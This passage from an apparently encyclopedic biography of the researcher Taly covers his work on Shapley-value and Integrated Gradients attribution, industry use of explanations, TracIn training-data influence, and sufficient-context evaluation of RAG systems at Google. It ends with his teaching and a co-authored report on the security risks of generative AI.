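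The strong-men model treats its two features identically, yet only IME gives them equal credit. To explain this, Merrick and Taly compared the applicant with one other applicant at a time, whose values stand in for the absent features. He scores 1 point higher than a man who lifts poorly, entirely because of lifting. He also scores 1 point higher than a woman who lifts poorly, but both features had to change, so each gets 1/2. He scores the same as another man who lifts well, so neither feature gets credit. Weighting these comparisons by 40%, 10% and 50% gives lifting 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.45 and being male 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, the same values KernelSHAP gives.

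Merrick and Taly proved that KernelSHAP, QII and IME all work this way. Each averages comparisons with single reference inputs, and they differ only in how they weight the references. SHAP does not fit the pattern, because the applicants it draws from depend on which features are present. Taly's former coauthor Sundararajan described the same variety of Shapley values in parallel work with Amir Najmi.

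### Choosing the comparison

The reference inputs determine which question an attribution answers, so Merrick and Taly proposed that the person asking for the explanation should choose them. They drew on psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For a student asking why an essay got a B+, a comparison with essays that got an A− is more useful than one with all the essays in the class. The earlier advice for Integrated Gradients was to look for a neutral baseline that contains no information.

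They tried the idea on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the difference, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed almost nothing. When they compared the applicant with only accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, recent accounts contributed 0.11 and the other three features 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. An applicant who saw only the first explanation would wrongly conclude that those three features didn't contribute to the rejection.

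They also proposed reporting the uncertainty of each attribution. Because an attribution is an average over sampled references, it has the usual 95% confidence interval of the mean plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation across N references. A second model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. With 100 references, the time of day had an attribution of −10, but the interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1, but the official KernelSHAP software at the time warned users who supplied more than 100 references.

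Even a precise average can mislead by hiding large effects that cancel out. Across the full data, time of day contributed only 3 rentals on average, yet it had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of individual comparisons. It added 140 rentals relative to a group of references with few rentals and subtracted 247 relative to a group with many. Merrick and Taly therefore advised users to check the spread before relying on the mean, and to group similar references if the spread is wide.

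The worked examples are good evidence that the reference matters, but Merrick and Taly did not test whether people understand the resulting explanations better. They used models with only five features each and picked two of their three cases because the predictions looked odd. They also ask for "relevant" references but give no general rule for deciding which are relevant, so a lender could choose the comparison that makes its model look most reasonable.

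Others doubted that the Shapley value suits the purpose at all. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which cites Merrick and Taly's work, argues that the value's mathematical properties may not match what people expect from an explanation. Still, the method has remained in use. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh (2026) presented ways of interpreting the numbers, and some alternatives, to a group of US insurance regulators.

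### Who used explanations

Taly and nine co-authors also studied how organizations used such methods. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019), they interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organizations. They presented the results in January 2020 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

Fiddler led about twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. These data scientists wanted help finding out why a model performed badly, noticing when incoming data drifted from the training data, answering customers' complaints and passing internal audits. The other thirty or so interviewees came from about twenty companies, universities and non-profits, and described how their organizations used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common technique,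 and Shapley values were its most common form.

Engineers were the main users of explanations, which they used to debug the models they had built. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses, of which five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people whom the decisions affected.

The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with experts' judgment, sometimes because the model had picked up a correlation with no causal basis. Some took too long to compute, and some could leak private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was slow and mostly turned up unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premiums. Many organizations also had no clear idea what they wanted an explanation for.

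The sample was not random, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each use was across industry. Most organizations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that helped run the study. Fiddler also had an interest in the answers, and one of the standard questions was whether explainability would help with the problems people had described. But because Fiddler sold explanations, it had little reason to play down consumers' use of them, which makes the main finding more credible.

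The finding mattered for Fiddler's business because the interviews suggested that companies would mostly buy explanations for their own staff. *AI Explains AI*, Martin's post on the blog of the chipmaker Nvidia, by contrast, introduced the company with a consumer whose loan application is rejected without explanation. Regulators were a more indirect market. US banking guidance calls for checks on models, so a bank's risk and legal teams review them before use, and explanations can help with that review. *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup* (Vanian, 2021) reported that Fiddler had raised $32 million and described its product as tools that help engineers monitor machine-learning systems.

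In a March 2020 post on Shapley values, Taly wrote that lenders often used them to prepare adverse action notices, which tell applicants why they did not get a loan. Bhatt and colleagues found a similar use at one company that worked with lenders. Its clients' support staff could tell a customer, for example, that age accounted for 55% of a decision, but the company did not yet show explanations to applicants directly. Such a percentage does not show which comparison it was based on, and Merrick and Taly had shown that the choice of comparison can change the numbers.

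### Talks, tutorials and posts

Taly spoke publicly to engineers and executives about why models' predictions should be explained. In a September 2019 conference talk, released on video as *Executive Briefing* (2020), he argued that developers need explanations to debug predictions, evaluators to check robustness and fairness, and users to decide whether to trust a model. He presented Integrated Gradients for neural networks and Shapley values for models built from decision trees.

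He also taught a tutorial with Gade, Krishnaram Kenthapadi of Amazon, and Sahin Cem Geyik and Varun Mithal of LinkedIn. They gave versions of it at the data-mining conference KDD in 2019, at FAT*, and at The Web Conference in April 2020, where it appeared as *Explainable AI in Industry* (2020). It covered practical lessons from search, hiring, sales, lending and fraud detection. Kenthapadi later joined Fiddler and, as its chief scientist, gave the talk *Responsible AI and ModelOps in Industry* (2022).

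Fiddler's marketing was less careful than Taly's research. After he spoke at a company event in late 2019, a Fiddler post called Integrated Gradients "a best-in-class technique" and stated that its axioms "uniquely define" it. Fiddler was praising its own head of data science's work, and it gave no comparison to support the first claim. The second claim leaves out the gaps in the uniqueness argument. Merrick and Taly had concluded that axioms do not guarantee a relevant explanation.

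Taly added more caveats in his posts from the spring of 2020. He recommended confidence intervals for Shapley values, since sampling makes them uncertain. In Fiddler's *AI Explained* that April, he described Integrated Gradients as much faster but warned that it cannot be applied directly to tree models.

In March, Aalok Shanbhag and Taly compared attributions with counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations vs. Attribution Based Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as earning $5,000 more. They recommended using both, because an important feature is not always a useful one to change. For example, if a lender requires a credit score above 650 and an income above $20,000, an applicant who falls short on both gains nothing by improving only one. Conversely, if most accepted applicants have no capital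 gains, an attribution will give little weight to an applicant's lack of them, even though having some might secure the loan.

Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change that alters the decision, but there is no obvious way to weigh a change in income against a change in credit score. An applicant who changes jobs to follow a suggestion to earn more also resets their length of employment, which may lower their score. Attributions can change after a small alteration to the input, even when the prediction stays the same. Shanbhag and Taly noted that this may reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the attribution method.

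One of the FAT* tutorial's instructors wrote about the conference in *FAccT 2020* (2020), an unsigned Fiddler post. It lists three problems researchers had yet to solve: agreeing on what an explanation should be, working out what different groups need from one, and finding ways to measure whether a technique works.

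## Return to Google and work on language models, from 2020

Taly returned to Google in July 2020, according to a professional profile. His latest documented title, research scientist at Google AI, comes from an undated speaker biography by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The biography describes his work as explainable AI and using language models to improve the quality of AI outputs. He still used a Google address when he taught at Stanford in autumn 2024.

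### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Taly's first papers after his return were still about explaining single decisions. In Shanbhag and Taly's earlier example, an applicant's credit score and income are both below a lender's minimums. The low score is sufficient for rejection, because the lender would reject the applicant whatever their income, but it is not necessary, because the low income would lead to rejection anyway.

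Attributions can hide this difference. If the reference is an accepted applicant, the Shapley value gives each shortfall half the credit for the rejection. The split would be the same if the lender rejected only people who failed both tests, even though each shortfall would then be necessary for the rejection and neither would be sufficient on its own.

Taly wrote *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) with David Watson, Limor Gultchin and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They argued that all successful explanations rest on necessity and sufficiency, brought several existing methods into one framework, and gave an algorithm for finding the factors that explain a decision in a given context. The algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that every factor it returns qualifies and it misses none that do. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024)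 later reported that many common explanation methods do not reliably identify features that are necessary or sufficient.

### From inputs to training examples

Feature attribution can show that a model relied on the word "lazy" when it classified a comment as abusive, but it can't show where the model learned to do that. Methods for measuring training data influence estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. Developers can use them to find mislabelled examples or to correct a particular error.

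The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for every example would take far too long. In 2020, Garima Pruthi, Taly's former coauthor Sundararajan and others proposed a cheaper estimate called TracIn. It uses the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. Each training step moves the model's weights a little against this gradient. If the gradients for a training example x and a test example x′ point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on x also reduces it on x′. TracIn adds up this effect over saved versions of the model:

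influence(x, x′) = Σ η_c ∇ℓ(x, θ_c) · ∇ℓ(x′, θ_c)

Here θ_c is the weights at checkpoint c, η_c is the training step size at that checkpoint, and ℓ is the loss. A training example with a positive score is a proponent of the correct prediction, and one with a negative score is an opponent.

BERT-Base, a language model of modest size, has 110 million weights, so researchers usually calculated influence from the last layer alone. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that this was the wrong layer to choose. (They print the formula with a minus sign, but their worked examples follow the version above.)

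Yeh and colleagues object that training examples on quite different subjects use the last layer in much the same way. The examples' gradients in that layer are large and often opposed, so they mostly cancel out over the whole training set. Each example still gets a large influence score, even though together they barely change the weights. Yeh and colleagues measured this with a cancellation ratio, which divides the total size of the weight changes from individual examples by the size of the net change.

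They first tried it on a small network that sorts news stories into four topics. Its 102 bias parameters, constants that the network adds regardless of the input, had a ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the other weights. The ratio rose from 1,863 in the first layer to 2,966 in the last. In a separate model for detecting toxic comments, using the last layer also tended to identify the same influential examples for different test sentences. The insurer in the deployment interviews had encountered a similar problem with its drivers.

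The first layer of a language model holds the word embeddings, a list of numbers for each word. In BERT-Base these embeddings contain 23 million weights, but a sentence produces gradients only for the words it contains, so comparing two sentences requires only the gradients for the words they share. Most models add the same start and end markers to every input, so even sentences that share no words can be compared.

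Comparing the gradients of shared words can capture meaning, because the gradient for a word passes back through all the later layers and so depends on how the sentence uses that word. Yeh and colleagues gave a model pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. The gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between a pair containing "I do not like him" and one containing "I do not like to read". The similarity was −0.05 when the other pair contained "not only started playing the piano".

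Each score can also be broken down by the words that the training and test comments share. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, contained both "lazy" and "end" and counted against the correct label for two toxic test comments. "Lazy" contributed −7.6 of the −9.2 total for the first, and "end" contributed −3.12 of the −3.45 total for the second.

### The deletion test

To check the scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the strongest proponents of a test sentence, retrained the model and recorded how far the probability of the correct label fell. They did the same with opponents, whose removal should raise that probability. For the toxicity data, they removed 10 to 100 of the 50,000 training comments at a time and averaged the results over 40 test comments. The experiment took 48,000 rounds of training.

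Removing proponents chosen using word embeddings lowered the probability by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for those chosen using the last layer. Removing opponents raised it by 0.149, compared with 0.023. The gaps were about as large for news stories and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Selecting examples mainly by the words they shared with the test sentence worked fairly well on comments and news, but had almost no effect on the third task, where one "not" can reverse the answer. The embeddings' gradients must therefore contain information beyond word overlap.

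The evidence was weaker for RoBERTa, a newer model than BERT. Removing proponents lowered the probability by 0.030 with word embeddings and raised it by 0.001 with the last layer, but each figure had a standard deviation of about 0.015. All the tests used models that choose a label, so they do not show which layer is best for a model that writes text.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the claim on larger models. They corrupted the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores and retrained the models. The embeddings did have the lowest cancellation ratios, but a layer's ratio was almost no help in predicting the retrained model's accuracy. Influence scores from early or middle layers usually gave the best results. With one small model, Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method did better than removing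 examples at random.

Vitel and Chhabra also found that the last layer did badly when they averaged scores in the usual way. But when they let each test example vote for the training examples to remove, TracIn on the last layer of Mistral 7B rose from twelfth place to first. Both their results and those of Yeh and colleagues can be correct, because Vitel and Chhabra were testing ways to clean a whole dataset, while Yeh and colleagues were trying to change single predictions. Still, the general advice to use the first layer is not well supported.

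Taly returned to the choice of training examples in a 2025 paper with Andrew Bai, Yeh and Cho-Jui Hsieh. A model trained further on a new task often forgets earlier ones, and a common remedy is to mix in some of the old examples. Their method favours examples the model used to get right and now gets wrong, and estimates where these are concentrated without running the model on extra examples.

### Sufficient context

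A language model can also answer questions using documents that a search system fetches, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the answer is wrong, the search may have missed the necessary facts, or the model may have misused documents that contained them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to distinguish these cases. Taly was one of the paper's six authors, and Hailey Joren did the work as an intern at Google.

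They define a context C, the text supplied with a question Q, as sufficient if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. The answer may require combining facts from the text, but not guessing a missing one. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to answer where Bob was born, but it would be if the text added that all her children were born there.

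*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A passage saying that the room was at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. A passage explaining that the error appears when someone mistypes an address or a site deletes a page is clearly relevant but insufficient.

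Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called the story of the room a myth. The first passage still counts as sufficient, because the definition requires only that the text support an answer, not that the answer be true. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a system in use doesn't have the correct answers and couldn't run a check that needed them. As a result, the check doesn't protect against documents that are wrong.

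To label examples automatically, Taly and his co-authors gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. The model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 question-context pairs. Checking only whether the context contained the known correct answer matched them on 81%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%, so Google's later claim of "at least 93%" accuracy was too strong.

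### When the documents fall short

Joren and colleagues then tested how models answered, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Pro (released in May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B (both June 2024), and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. These models are old as of late 2026, so their error rates do not describe current models. The table gives the results on the hand-labelled questions, as percentages.

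| Model | Sufficient context: correct / declined / wrong | Insufficient context: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Better search would not remove all the errors, since every model made some even with sufficient context. The larger problem was wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Gemini, for example, answered two in five of those questions incorrectly when it should have said that it did not know.

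On three standard collections of questions, the models also gave many correct answers when the documents were insufficient. The larger ones were right in 35–62% of such cases. Sometimes the model already knew the answer from training, had a good chance of guessing it because the question allowed only yes or no, or knew the part that the documents left out. The automatic rater also made some mistakes. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

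Having documents also made the models less likely to decline. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is intended, since documents are fetched to help a model answer, but wrong answers increased too. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient documents, so the comparison exaggerates the effect if those questions were also harder. The experiments did not directly test the plausible suggestion that extra text makes a model overconfident.

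### Deciding when to answer

Joren and colleagues wanted a system that would decline to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. They combined a smaller, cheaper rater's judgment of whether the context was sufficient with the model's self-reported confidence. For Gemma, they estimated confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and prompting the model several times to judge whether each was correct. That many queries would have been too expensive for Gemini and GPT-4o, so they prompted those models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

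A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, used the two signals to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The operator then chooses a cut-off for withholding answers. A strict cut-off leaves more questions unanswered but makes the remaining answers more reliable, which might suit a medical service.

Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% in many settings, compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, just over 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia, when it answered only the questions with the best scores. Gemini gained over 5% on the same collection when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not improve accuracy on a harder collection, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall.

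The group also tried to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to decline questions by replacing the answers in a fifth of its new training examples with "I don't know". On the harder collection, the original model had declined 11.8% of questions and answered 59.4% wrongly. After training on examples chosen for their insufficient context, it declined only 2.2% and answered 74.8% wrongly. Filtering the original model's answers worked better here than retraining it.

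Taly also helped make such systems faster. With eleven others, he co-wrote *Speculative RAG* (Wang and Wang, 2024), in which a small specialist model writes several draft answers at once, each from a different subset of the documents, and a larger model checks them in a single pass. The best reported result was on a set of public-health questions, where this method raised accuracy by up to 12.97% and cut waiting time by 50.83%.

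### Use in Google's products

By May 2025, Google had used ideas from the sufficient-context work in a tool for Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. The tool reorders the retrieved passages before the model reads them. Rashtchian and Juan describe it as ranking passages by relevance, although they argue in the same post that relevance alone is the wrong thing to measure.

A later product is closer to the paper. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) introduced a system whose Sufficient Context Agent compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and requests another search. If a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the system searches again for terms such as "rashes". Joren and colleagues had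 mentioned repeated searching as a use they had not explored.

Google released the system as a public preview in June 2026. It answered 90.1% of 824 difficult questions correctly, even when it first had to choose the right document collection from four. Google reports a gain of up to 34% over ordinary RAG, but the new system also plans its searches and rewrites queries, so the sufficiency check may account for only part of that gain. The announcement does not credit Taly, though the 2025 post credits him for the original research.

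### Teaching and AI safety

Taly's most direct contribution to the public discussion of AI safety is *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023), a 52-page report listed in dblp. His 22 co-authors include his former adviser John Mitchell, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The report's positions are the group's, and the author list does not show which parts Taly wrote.

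In 2024, he gave a tutorial at KDD with Mehrnoosh Sameki and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, who had worked with him on the earlier explainability tutorials. It covered evaluating language models and grounding them, which means tying their answers to sources.

He also taught CS329T, a Stanford course on making language models more trustworthy, with Mitchell and Anupam Datta in the autumns of 2023 and 2024. Datta had helped develop QII, one of the attribution methods that Merrick and Taly compared at Fiddler. According to Stanford's 2023 course page, students began by evaluating a question-answering RAG system, then spent most of the term on their own project. The lectures drew on topics such as whether answers are grounded in sources, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, privacy, fairness and adversarial attacks. The 2024 page also emphasizes projects and lists earlier offerings in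 2021 and 2022.

Searches found no paper or public statement by Taly from 2026. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists no papers by him after the two RAG papers at the 2025 ICLR conference. None of the titles on his dblp page, which runs to September 2025, mentions alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.
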